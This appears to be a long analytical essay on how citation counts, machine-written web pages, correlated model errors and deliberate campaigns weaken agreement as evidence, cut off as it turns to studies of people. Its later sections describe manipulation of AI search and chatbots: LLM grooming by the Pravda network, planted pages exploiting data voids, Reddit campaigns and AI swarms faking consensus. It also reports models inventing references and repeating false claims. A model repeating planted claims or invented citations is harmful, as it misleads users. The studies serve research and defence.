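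Dougherty and Horne also looked for statistical errors in 45,144 psychology articles. Articles with at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for the rest. But after they adjusted for the number of tests in each article, its year and other factors, citations did not predict the rate of errors. Together, these studies suggest that, for published results in these fields, a high citation count is about as likely for a false finding as for a true one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). They don't establish that false findings attract more citations.

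A failed replication should greatly reduce people's trust in a finding. Holzmeister and colleagues report an estimate that, in one large psychology project, a failure lowered the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 6%. Citations respond much less. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little change in citations after 95 replications from that project. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) studied critical comments on earlier papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Few people cited the comments, and the original papers received as many citations as before, even when a comment had shown serious problems.

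*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports the most encouraging result. Citations of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate fell by an estimated average of 14% over the next 14 years, with the effect growing over time. Citations can fall less than belief does, since some authors may cite a discredited paper for its method or as an example of a mistake. This can't explain much of the difference, though, because only 12% of citations in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample mentioned the failure.

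### Language models and much-cited papers

Researchers now ask language models to suggest references, and the models tend to suggest papers that are already popular. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models wrote reference lists. The models strongly favoured papers that had many citations, appeared in prestigious journals or conferences, had short titles, or were recent.

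Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors more directly. They removed citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacement sentences with their own citations. The models cited popular papers more often than the human authors had, as in Algaba's experiments. They also cited older papers more often, which Algaba's models did not, perhaps because the two studies gave the models different tasks.

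Liu and colleagues also found that the models were less critical of the papers they cited than human authors were. The models' preference for popular, older work was strongest when contrasting findings, where human authors more often cited recent, little-known papers. In the muscle disease literature, the contrary evidence was in little-known papers, so a model with these habits would probably have missed it. However, human authors often cite people in their own social circle, especially to support a point, while the models cited more widely. That might help a good paper by an outsider reach new readers.

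The experiment tested what models write uncorrected, but a careful author could reject their suggestions. If authors mostly accept them, small preferences can add up. In the example of two equally good papers, new authors favoured each paper only in proportion to its existing citations, and the less popular paper always kept some share. If authors or their models favour the leader more strongly, for instance in proportion to the square of its citations, one paper eventually receives nearly all the new citations, and which one may depend on who happened to cite it first.

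### References to papers that do not exist

Language models also invent references. Some name a paper that nobody wrote, and others attach wrong details to a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference that credited a real computing-education paper entirely to other prominent researchers in the field. At the conference it studied most closely, confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference across three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent event.

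In the largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references to real works don't match any database, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections, and 1.9% in a collection of social science preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). Projected to the end of the year, the excess came to 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, which suggests that many authors had accepted a model's list without checking every item.

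Reviewers also missed most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% got past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint site. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references and were later published in journals, and found that 85% of those references remained in the published versions.

The invented references also favoured prominent researchers. Where the named authors were real people, they had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the affected papers showed the same bias, perhaps because a model had suggested many of those too.

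Titles are easy to look up, and software can now do this for a whole reference list, but it is much harder to check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues think citations of real papers that don't support the claim are more common than invented references, and Greenberg found several in the literature on muscle disease long before language models could have written them.

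Even looking up a title is becoming less reliable. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries already existed for a growing share of the references they could not trace to any real publication. An author or an AI agent that searches for one of these titles will find a record with citations and may conclude that the paper exists. Several authors may cite the same invented paper, which none of them has read, because they copied one another or because their models invented the same title. The study does not separate these cases.

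The study's own method is open to the same error. It classed a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented paper would be classed as genuine once enough authors had cited it.

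## What machine writing does to independence

A page written by a language model can report new information. A surveyor can measure a bridge, for instance, and publish a model's write-up of the notes. People can also copy without using a model, by retyping a figure from a travel site. So the share of web pages written by models doesn't measure the share that repeat other pages.

Machine writing threatens independence in two ways. Rewording text now takes so little effort that many more reports that look separate can come from one origin. Authors who use the same few models may also publish the same errors without having read each other's pages.

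### How much of the web is machine-written

The share of web pages that are machine-written depends on whether one counts all pages or only new ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) analysed about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using Open Pangram, a program that recognises the style of language models. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The overall figure is lower because much of the web is older than ChatGPT.

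The share also varied by type of site. In samples from 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of those flags were probably mistakes, so some of the flags on .edu and .gov pages may be too.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite, gives a higher figure for new writing. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026. A year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were mainly machine-written, and the share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite's figure is higher than Pew's third partly because Graphite counted only articles,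 leaving out pages such as shop listings, and partly because Pew's figure covers everything since 2022, including the months when few people used these tools.

In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive. They estimate that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. For English pages alone, they estimate 33%, more than three times Pew's figure, although both studies used Open Pangram.

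Part of the difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true share of machine-written pages is *p*, then:

share flagged = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the error rates from texts of known authorship and from pages older than ChatGPT, then inferred the true share from them. But this correction may not explain the whole gap. If *f* is 1%, a detector that flags 10% of pages when the true share is 33% must miss about 72% of the machine-written ones. The two studies probably also counted different things. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and may have counted lighter editing than Pew did.

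They also found that the overall share is rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The overall share can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off, as Graphite found it did, because new pages make up a growing part of the web. But that rise should slow over time. The acceleration may come from pages that Graphite leaves out, or from people using models to rewrite old pages.

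A detector that falls behind new models can also make the share of machine-written sites seem to level off when it hasn't. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites by testing 15 pages from each. They judged 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 to be mostly machine-written, and their method mislabelled only about 0.1% of human-written test sites. But in September 2026 they made 67 test sites with the latest version of a commercial website builder, and the method recognised none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so the 20.9% is a lower bound. The commercial version of Pangram recognised all 67, but would have cost over 300 times as much to run on the full sample.

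### How much of it gets counted

Most of these pages affect a count only if a person or program finds them. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Machine-written articles made up 14% of the articles there and 7% of those ranked first. They also made up 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. These shares are far below the half of new articles that are machine-written, though search results also include old articles.

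Links may explain some of this. Visokay and colleagues divided web domains into six groups by PageRank. Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which has about 900 domains, including those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which has 90% of all domains. The top group had about 4% of the pages across the years studied but 30% of the total PageRank. Weighting pages by links therefore gives machine writing less influence than counting every page equally.

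Bing seems to have done less to keep such pages down. The researchers He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and for 44% of them, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others. How-to questions may turn up more machine-written material than most searches do, and a site can be mostly machine-written even if the page in the results is not.

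A machine-written site can also inherit popularity. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Any remaining link to the nonprofit's home page from the 1990s now looks like an endorsement of the blog. Two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites in the Bing results had pages archived before 2023. Some had been dormant, while others had switched from human authors to models.

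The share of cited pages that are machine-written varies widely between chatbots. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could read. The detector judged about 16% of those pages to be machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably underestimates, because the detector missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

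The machine-written sources were mostly obscure. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the machine-written pages. This partly supports the objection that low-ranked pages hardly count. The objection is weakest when no prominent site answers a question, such as the length of a minor bridge, and a chatbot has to rely on obscure pages.

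Different systems at least tend to read different pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Grossman and colleagues of 11,500 queries to Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini. On average, two systems shared less than a fifth of the sources they used between them. For two lists of ten, that is about three shared sources. So two systems that agree have often read different pages, although those pages may still have the same origin.

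Each system's selection can be narrow, however. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, searched for 1,901 news events with three search engines and four language models. The language models returned less diverse news sources. For local users, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. That probably means fewer reports from journalists near the events.

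### Whether retrieval prefers a machine's rewording

Many AI systems find documents with a neural retriever, a program that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues had a language model reword human-written passages, then put both versions in one collection. They reported that neural retrievers tend to rank the machine's reworded copies above the human-written originals.

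Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with four retrievers. On a set of scientific claims, one of them ranked a relevant machine-written passage first for 24.7% of claims and a relevant human-written one first for 15.3%. But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. Without this training, one of the retrievers, Contriever, favored human-written passages by 27.7% to 22.7%; with it, Contriever favored machine-written ones by 31.0% to 24.0%. Training retrievers on machine-written passages made them strongly favor machine writing.

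Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, after testing 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers that had learned mainly from relevance labels favoured machine-written text almost everywhere, while the other eight had mixed preferences. Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn the preference from the labels. In MS MARCO, the passages people marked as relevant have more predictable wording than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewordings differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate this style with relevance will favour machine-written text.

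Predictable wording can't fully explain the retrievers' preference for machine text, because its correlation with their scores was never stronger than −0.033. Xion and Nejdl also found that predictable wording was hardly better than chance at identifying relevant passages. The retrievers seem to have learned a broader difference in style. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of the retrievers' numbers that reflected this difference, the preference shrank.

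These experiments compare passages only by how well their text matches a question, whereas web search engines also use links and other signals. That may be why Google's results contain few machine-written articles, even if neural retrievers favour their style. A company that searches its own files has no links to offset this preference. If employees ask a model to summarise a report ten times, the summaries may push the report out of the results. Older retrieval methods, which match individual words, do not consistently favour human-written or machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

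### Models that make the same mistakes

Two authors who have never met and have read none of the same pages may ask different models for the length of the bridge and publish the answers. The models were probably trained on many of the same texts. If the travel site's figure of 412 metres was in both sets of training data, both models may repeat it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It compared models in pairs and counted only the questions both had got wrong, because accurate models will agree on right answers anyway. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly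 ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. But so did accurate models from different companies, which suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who had never met would also agree on wrong answers more than 33% of the time. And if the answer key itself is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will be counted as sharing an error. Such questions would make up a larger share of the best models' recorded errors, which could explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy. These objections bear more on the cause of the agreement than on its value as evidence. A tempting mistake misleads a reader who counts how many models agree, whether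 the models learned it from one page or each made it separately.

The similarity extends to questions without a right answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

Models can fail on the same questions, and they can give the same wrong answer when they fail. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers are random, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, that falls to 90%. If they also tend to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, it falls to 85%.

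### What it means when five models agree

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. By the formula for the effective number of sources, five models with this correlation are worth 1.96 independent ones, nine are worth 2.18, and an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

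The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number under independence was less than one. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

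Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the effective number was also about 2 when the models had to pick the better of two answers to a question. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more or less correlated.

For the bridge, suppose five models each have a reliability of 0.7 and all give 412. If they were independent, the probability that 412 is right would be 0.99. If the five are worth about two independent ones, it is about 0.84. Agreement among five models then deserves about as much trust as agreement between two surveyors, provided the correlation for bridge lengths is similar to the one for Kohli's sentences.

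Asking one model five times provides even less independent evidence. Bara measured a correlation of 0.719 between a small model's repeated readings of one memo. At that correlation, five readings are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

Using models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, then:

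share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose *p*, the share of false claims that each model accepts, is 20%. Two independent models would both accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families in one of their tests, both would accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, both would accept 8.2%. In this example, making the models more accurate helps more than choosing them from different families. If *p* is halved to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share that both accept falls to 4.2%.

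The measured benefit of mixing model families was smaller still. That test read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Gorbett and colleagues can sometimes prove, without an answer key, that models share an error. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only that 61 is greater, this method can't detect their shared mistake, because neither model contradicts itself.

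The formula also shows that agreement between better models can be more reliable even when their errors are more alike. Two weak models that each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.2, jointly accept 7.2%. Two strong models that each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, jointly accept 3.1%, so someone who trusts their agreement will be misled less than half as often. It would still be a mistake to treat the second strong model as an independent check, because once one strong model has accepted a false claim, the other will accept it 62% of the time, compared with 36% for the weak pair.

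All these figures are for models that answer from their training. Five models that search the web first may also have found the same page, or five rewordings of it. If they all repeat what they read, their agreement counts as one report, however different the models are.

### When an answer becomes a source

A chatbot answers a question from pages it has found. Someone publishes the answer, and the next chatbot finds it along with the original pages. "Brazilian aardvark" became an accepted name through the same kind of loop, but that loop involved a student, several journalists and a Wikipedia editor. A model can take just minutes to write a page that a later model will cite, and nobody needs to intend to deceive.

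The loop can do more than preserve an error, because many systems answer with whatever most of their sources say. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 pages give the bridge's length as 412 metres and the rest give 421. Each new page comes from a system that reads three existing pages at random and publishes the figure that at least two of them give. If the current share of pages with 412 is *x*, then:

probability that the next page gives 412 = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

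When 60% of pages give 412, this probability is 64.8%. The new pages therefore give 412 slightly more often than the old ones did, and the next systems will give it more often still. By the time there are 100,000 pages, typically about 95% of them will give 412. If each system had copied a single page at random, the share would have stayed near 60%. In both cases, the 99,000 new pages add no evidence about the bridge.

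Systems that correct errors can stop this. Suppose that 421 is the right length, and that a fixed share of new pages come from systems that consult a survey and publish 421 whatever figure other pages give. If the share is 5%, the wrong figure eventually settles at about 94% of pages. If it is 20%, the wrong figure falls below half by the time the number of pages has tripled, and eventually almost disappears. If the share is above one new page in nine, the wrong figure ends up in the minority however popular it was at first.

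This calculation supports the view that models may improve the web. Not all of them have to check their answers, as long as enough do and the checks are sound. But a model that "corrects" a page from memory may not be drawing on a survey. If its training data contained the travel site's error, it will change 421 to 412, and so will every other model that shares the error. Real systems also don't pick pages at random. A ranking that favours surveys would help the correct figure spread, while one that favours the most common figure would speed up the loop.

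The evidence from real systems covers only parts of the loop. People publish large amounts of machine-written text, and the chatbots that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested cited some of it. But their audit relied on a detector, which only estimates whether a model wrote a page, so it can't show how many of the machine-written pages they cited repeated an earlier chatbot's answer. Some may have contained an expert's own findings in a model's words.

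Training creates a slower version of the loop. Developers train new models largely on text from the crawlable web, including pages that older models generated. An error on a page generated in 2026 can therefore appear in the answers of several companies' models in 2027. A reader who asks those models and searches the web may find the same figure everywhere, with no sign that it came from one page.

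## Agreement manufactured on purpose

Errors can spread unintentionally through copying, training data and search results, but other claims spread because somebody wants them to look widely accepted. A supplement seller, a political campaign or a government can publish one claim many times under different names. The cheaper this is, the less other people can infer about a claim's reliability from how often it appears.

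### The cost of fifty pages

Suppose a claim appears on fifty websites. If a person spent half a day writing each page, the pages took 25 working days in total, which suggests that many people believed the claim or that somebody had a lot to gain from it. If a language model wrote all fifty in an afternoon, even a slight motive would have been enough for someone to produce them.

In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) reports that fakes that took considerable effort only a few years ago are now easy to make. While finishing a story for the news organisation ProPublica, Elliott feared having missed something major, because Google's AI answers were drawing on a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil storage business matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and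 a doctor's office.

By Bayes' rule, campaigns that publish cheaply can make a claim's popularity much weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose that, without campaigns, a claim reaches fifty sites with probability 0.20 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. Finding it on fifty sites then multiplies the odds that it is true by 10, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.91. Now suppose that campaigns carry a further 2% of true claims and 18% of false ones to fifty sites. The probabilities of reaching fifty sites become 0.22 and 0.20, so finding the claim there multiplies its odds by only 1.1 and raises the probability that it is true from 0.50 to 0.52.

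Popularity becomes evidence against a claim once campaigns favour false claims by more than ordinary publishing favours true ones, which in this example is 0.18. Suppose campaigns carry 2% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The factor is then 0.22/0.32, or 0.69, and a claim that started at a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.41 if it appears on fifty sites and rises to 0.53 if it appears on fewer.

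Campaigns may favour false claims because a true claim with good evidence often spreads unaided, which leaves less reason to pay for it. But many campaigns promote true claims, as when companies advertise real advantages or health agencies publicise sound advice. The incentive also depends on the subject. Hardly anyone would pay to spread a wrong length for a bridge, so fifty pages that agree on a bridge's length are still fairly good evidence if their authors worked separately. Fifty pages that praise a diet pill deserve much less weight.

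The cost of a campaign deters anyone who stands to gain less than that from it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise a research topic they had made up, and the firm put up 13 posts within 28 minutes. At that price, fifty posts would cost about $54, so a campaign of that size would be worthwhile for anyone who stood to gain more than that. High prices never stopped governments, but they did stop the far larger number of people with little to gain.

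A newspaper may also lose subscribers or a libel case if it prints a false story, though usually not if the story is true. This risk makes a report informative even when printing is free, but it doesn't affect an unknown site that its owner can abandon tomorrow.

The same problem occurs in computer networks that give each participant one vote. In 2002, John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Someone who secretly owns fifty sites can use them in the same way to mislead anyone who judges a claim by how many sites repeat it. Bara named "epistemic Sybils" after this attack, but they can also arise when people honestly repeat a claim. If honest copiers pick claims at random, their copying doesn't change the odds that a repeated claim is true. An attacker instead picks claims that would otherwise get little support, and those are more often false.

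### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots in this way. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Many of the sites are named after a city, a country or a politician, which makes them look like separate outlets. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, or about 2,000 per site each month. One of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

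Since so few people read the sites, some researchers concluded that the sites were meant for AI systems. The researchers call this "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a claim so that language models learn it in training or find it when they search. For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

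Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported much lower rates a few months later. They asked four chatbots each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim. Most of the other answers citing Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

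The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. Questions of the third kind accounted for 150 of the 450 answers, and about 151 of all the answers repeated a claim. So the overall rate alone can't show how often an ordinary user would be misled. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told the German broadcaster DW that the neutral and leading questions also produced misinformation, though less often.

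NewsGuard also asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and requested a yes or no followed by an explanation and sources. That wording encourages the chatbot to check the claim. The two teams also counted answers differently. NewsGuard classed an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution attached, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim.

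Wording can't explain all of the difference between the two studies' results, because both teams used the same words to ask whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated that claim as fact. The second study tested fewer chatbots and ran in late April 2025, when they may already have been able to find more reliable information in press coverage of NewsGuard's report.

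Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published little or nothing. The chatbots never cited a Pravda site when asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They cited one in 12.5% of answers to five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and in about 9% of answers to five questions taken from NewsGuard. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for nearly all of these citations, citing Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers.

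They also doubt that the network aims at data voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets cover the subject. But a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without aiming at them. The evidence counts against the idea that three million articles can drown out good reporting on a well-covered subject, but the network may still supply the answer where nobody else has written one. Neither study separated what the models learned in training from what they found by searching, so neither can show whether grooming affects training.

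Searching the web seems to have changed how chatbots fail. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), leading chatbots repeated false news claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, as they began to search the web, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard classifies each response as repeating the claim, debunking it or declining to answer, so debunks must have risen too, from 51% to 65%, and many of the new answers were right.

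The 2026 audits fit the data-void explanation fairly well. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, who asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They left out the malicious style of question, and fact-checks of all the claims existed. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

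The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

The highest rates come from questions that researchers built around data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

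One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral once simply answered yes. Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's statement, but added that the reports it had found all came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation.

When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 known propaganda sites to exclude, those sites appeared in its search results for one of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but excluding listed sites can't remove a claim that has already spread to sites not on the list.

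### How few pages it takes

A single page can be enough to manufacture agreement on a subject that nobody else has written about. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a joke article on his personal website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Germain recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that both systems were soon repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the page had no competition because almost nobody had ever searched for the topic. A user who asked both systems would have seen them agree, but both answers would have come from Germain's article.

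The publicity soon supplied the missing information. On 25 February a reader commenting on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described Germain's article as deliberately fake and explained the experiment. Most planted pages never get such publicity.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They chose 56 subjects with little reliable coverage, published one page about each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from the page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% when the page was on a better-established site. The chatbots attached a warning to only 27% of the material they used or cited. Users who phrased their questions sceptically were only slightly better protected. The 31% and 42% figures measure how often a page got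 into an answer, and some of those answers may have left users unconvinced.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI search services were much more likely to cite planted articles when the subject had no existing coverage. The researchers published articles on ordinary public platforms and then questioned ten services for a week. Eight cited the articles about a concept the researchers had invented. Only three cited the articles that argued for a position on a widely discussed subject, and distinctive phrases from those articles rarely appeared in the answers. The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles, since one article on a site that a service already frequently cited had more effect than 20 matching posts on sites it rarely cited.

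This can be reconciled with the earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which eight planted copies overturned most of an agent's correct answers even though the true passage was still available. In that experiment, there was only one true passage against up to eight false ones. A subject with one accurate page is nearly as vulnerable to planted copies as a subject with none, and the length of a minor bridge could easily be such a subject.

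Companies have mostly responded by correcting the answers that testers showed them. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had updated some of its answers, but objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. Because the questions are rare, these tests are a poor way to estimate how often people are misled. But someone who asks a rare question, such as whether an obscure supplement is safe for a child, could still be misled. Correcting one answer also doesn't prevent the same manipulation on another subject.

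### Accounts that imitate a crowd

People also judge what others think from comments, reviews and posts, where each account seems to be one person. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that could coordinate, join online communities and fabricate a consensus. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text at the same time. Agents that adapt to the people around them would be harder to recognise. The article doesn't measure how much of today's online agreement is fake.

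Commercial versions can be simpler. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that companies were using the discussion site Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In such cases, a fake crowd reaches both the people who read the discussion and the AI systems that later cite it as public opinion.

Even a small chance that a crowd is fake limits how much its agreement can prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one party runs most of the accounts in a discussion and would have them support a claim whether or not it was true. Most accounts will then support a false claim at least 5% of the time and a true one at most 100% of the time. Their support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by no more than 20, whether there are fifty accounts or a million.

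Perfect agreement can be even weaker evidence. Fifty independent people who are each right 70% of the time would all give the right answer in only about one in 56 million discussions. If fake crowds that always agree turn up in 5% of discussions, a unanimous crowd is almost certainly fake, and its agreement doesn't change the odds that its answer is right. A fake crowd with a few dissenters would be more convincing.

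The limit also depends on how common readers think fake crowds are. Someone who thinks a crowd has a 50% chance of being fake, when the real chance is 5%, will let it at most double the odds, and so will ignore most of the evidence that real crowds provide. Alyukov and colleagues similarly warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, and that alarm about disinformation can make people distrust accurate reporting as well.

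## How people and language models count repeated reports

Planting a claim on fifty websites achieves little if readers see that all fifty trace back to one party and count them as one source. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people count this way, and more recently researchers have run similar tests on language models. In most of these experiments, repeating a single source made a claim more convincing, even when the text showed that the source was the same.

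### Four articles that cite one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people in the United States read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and one article that predicted the opposite. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four predicting growth all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

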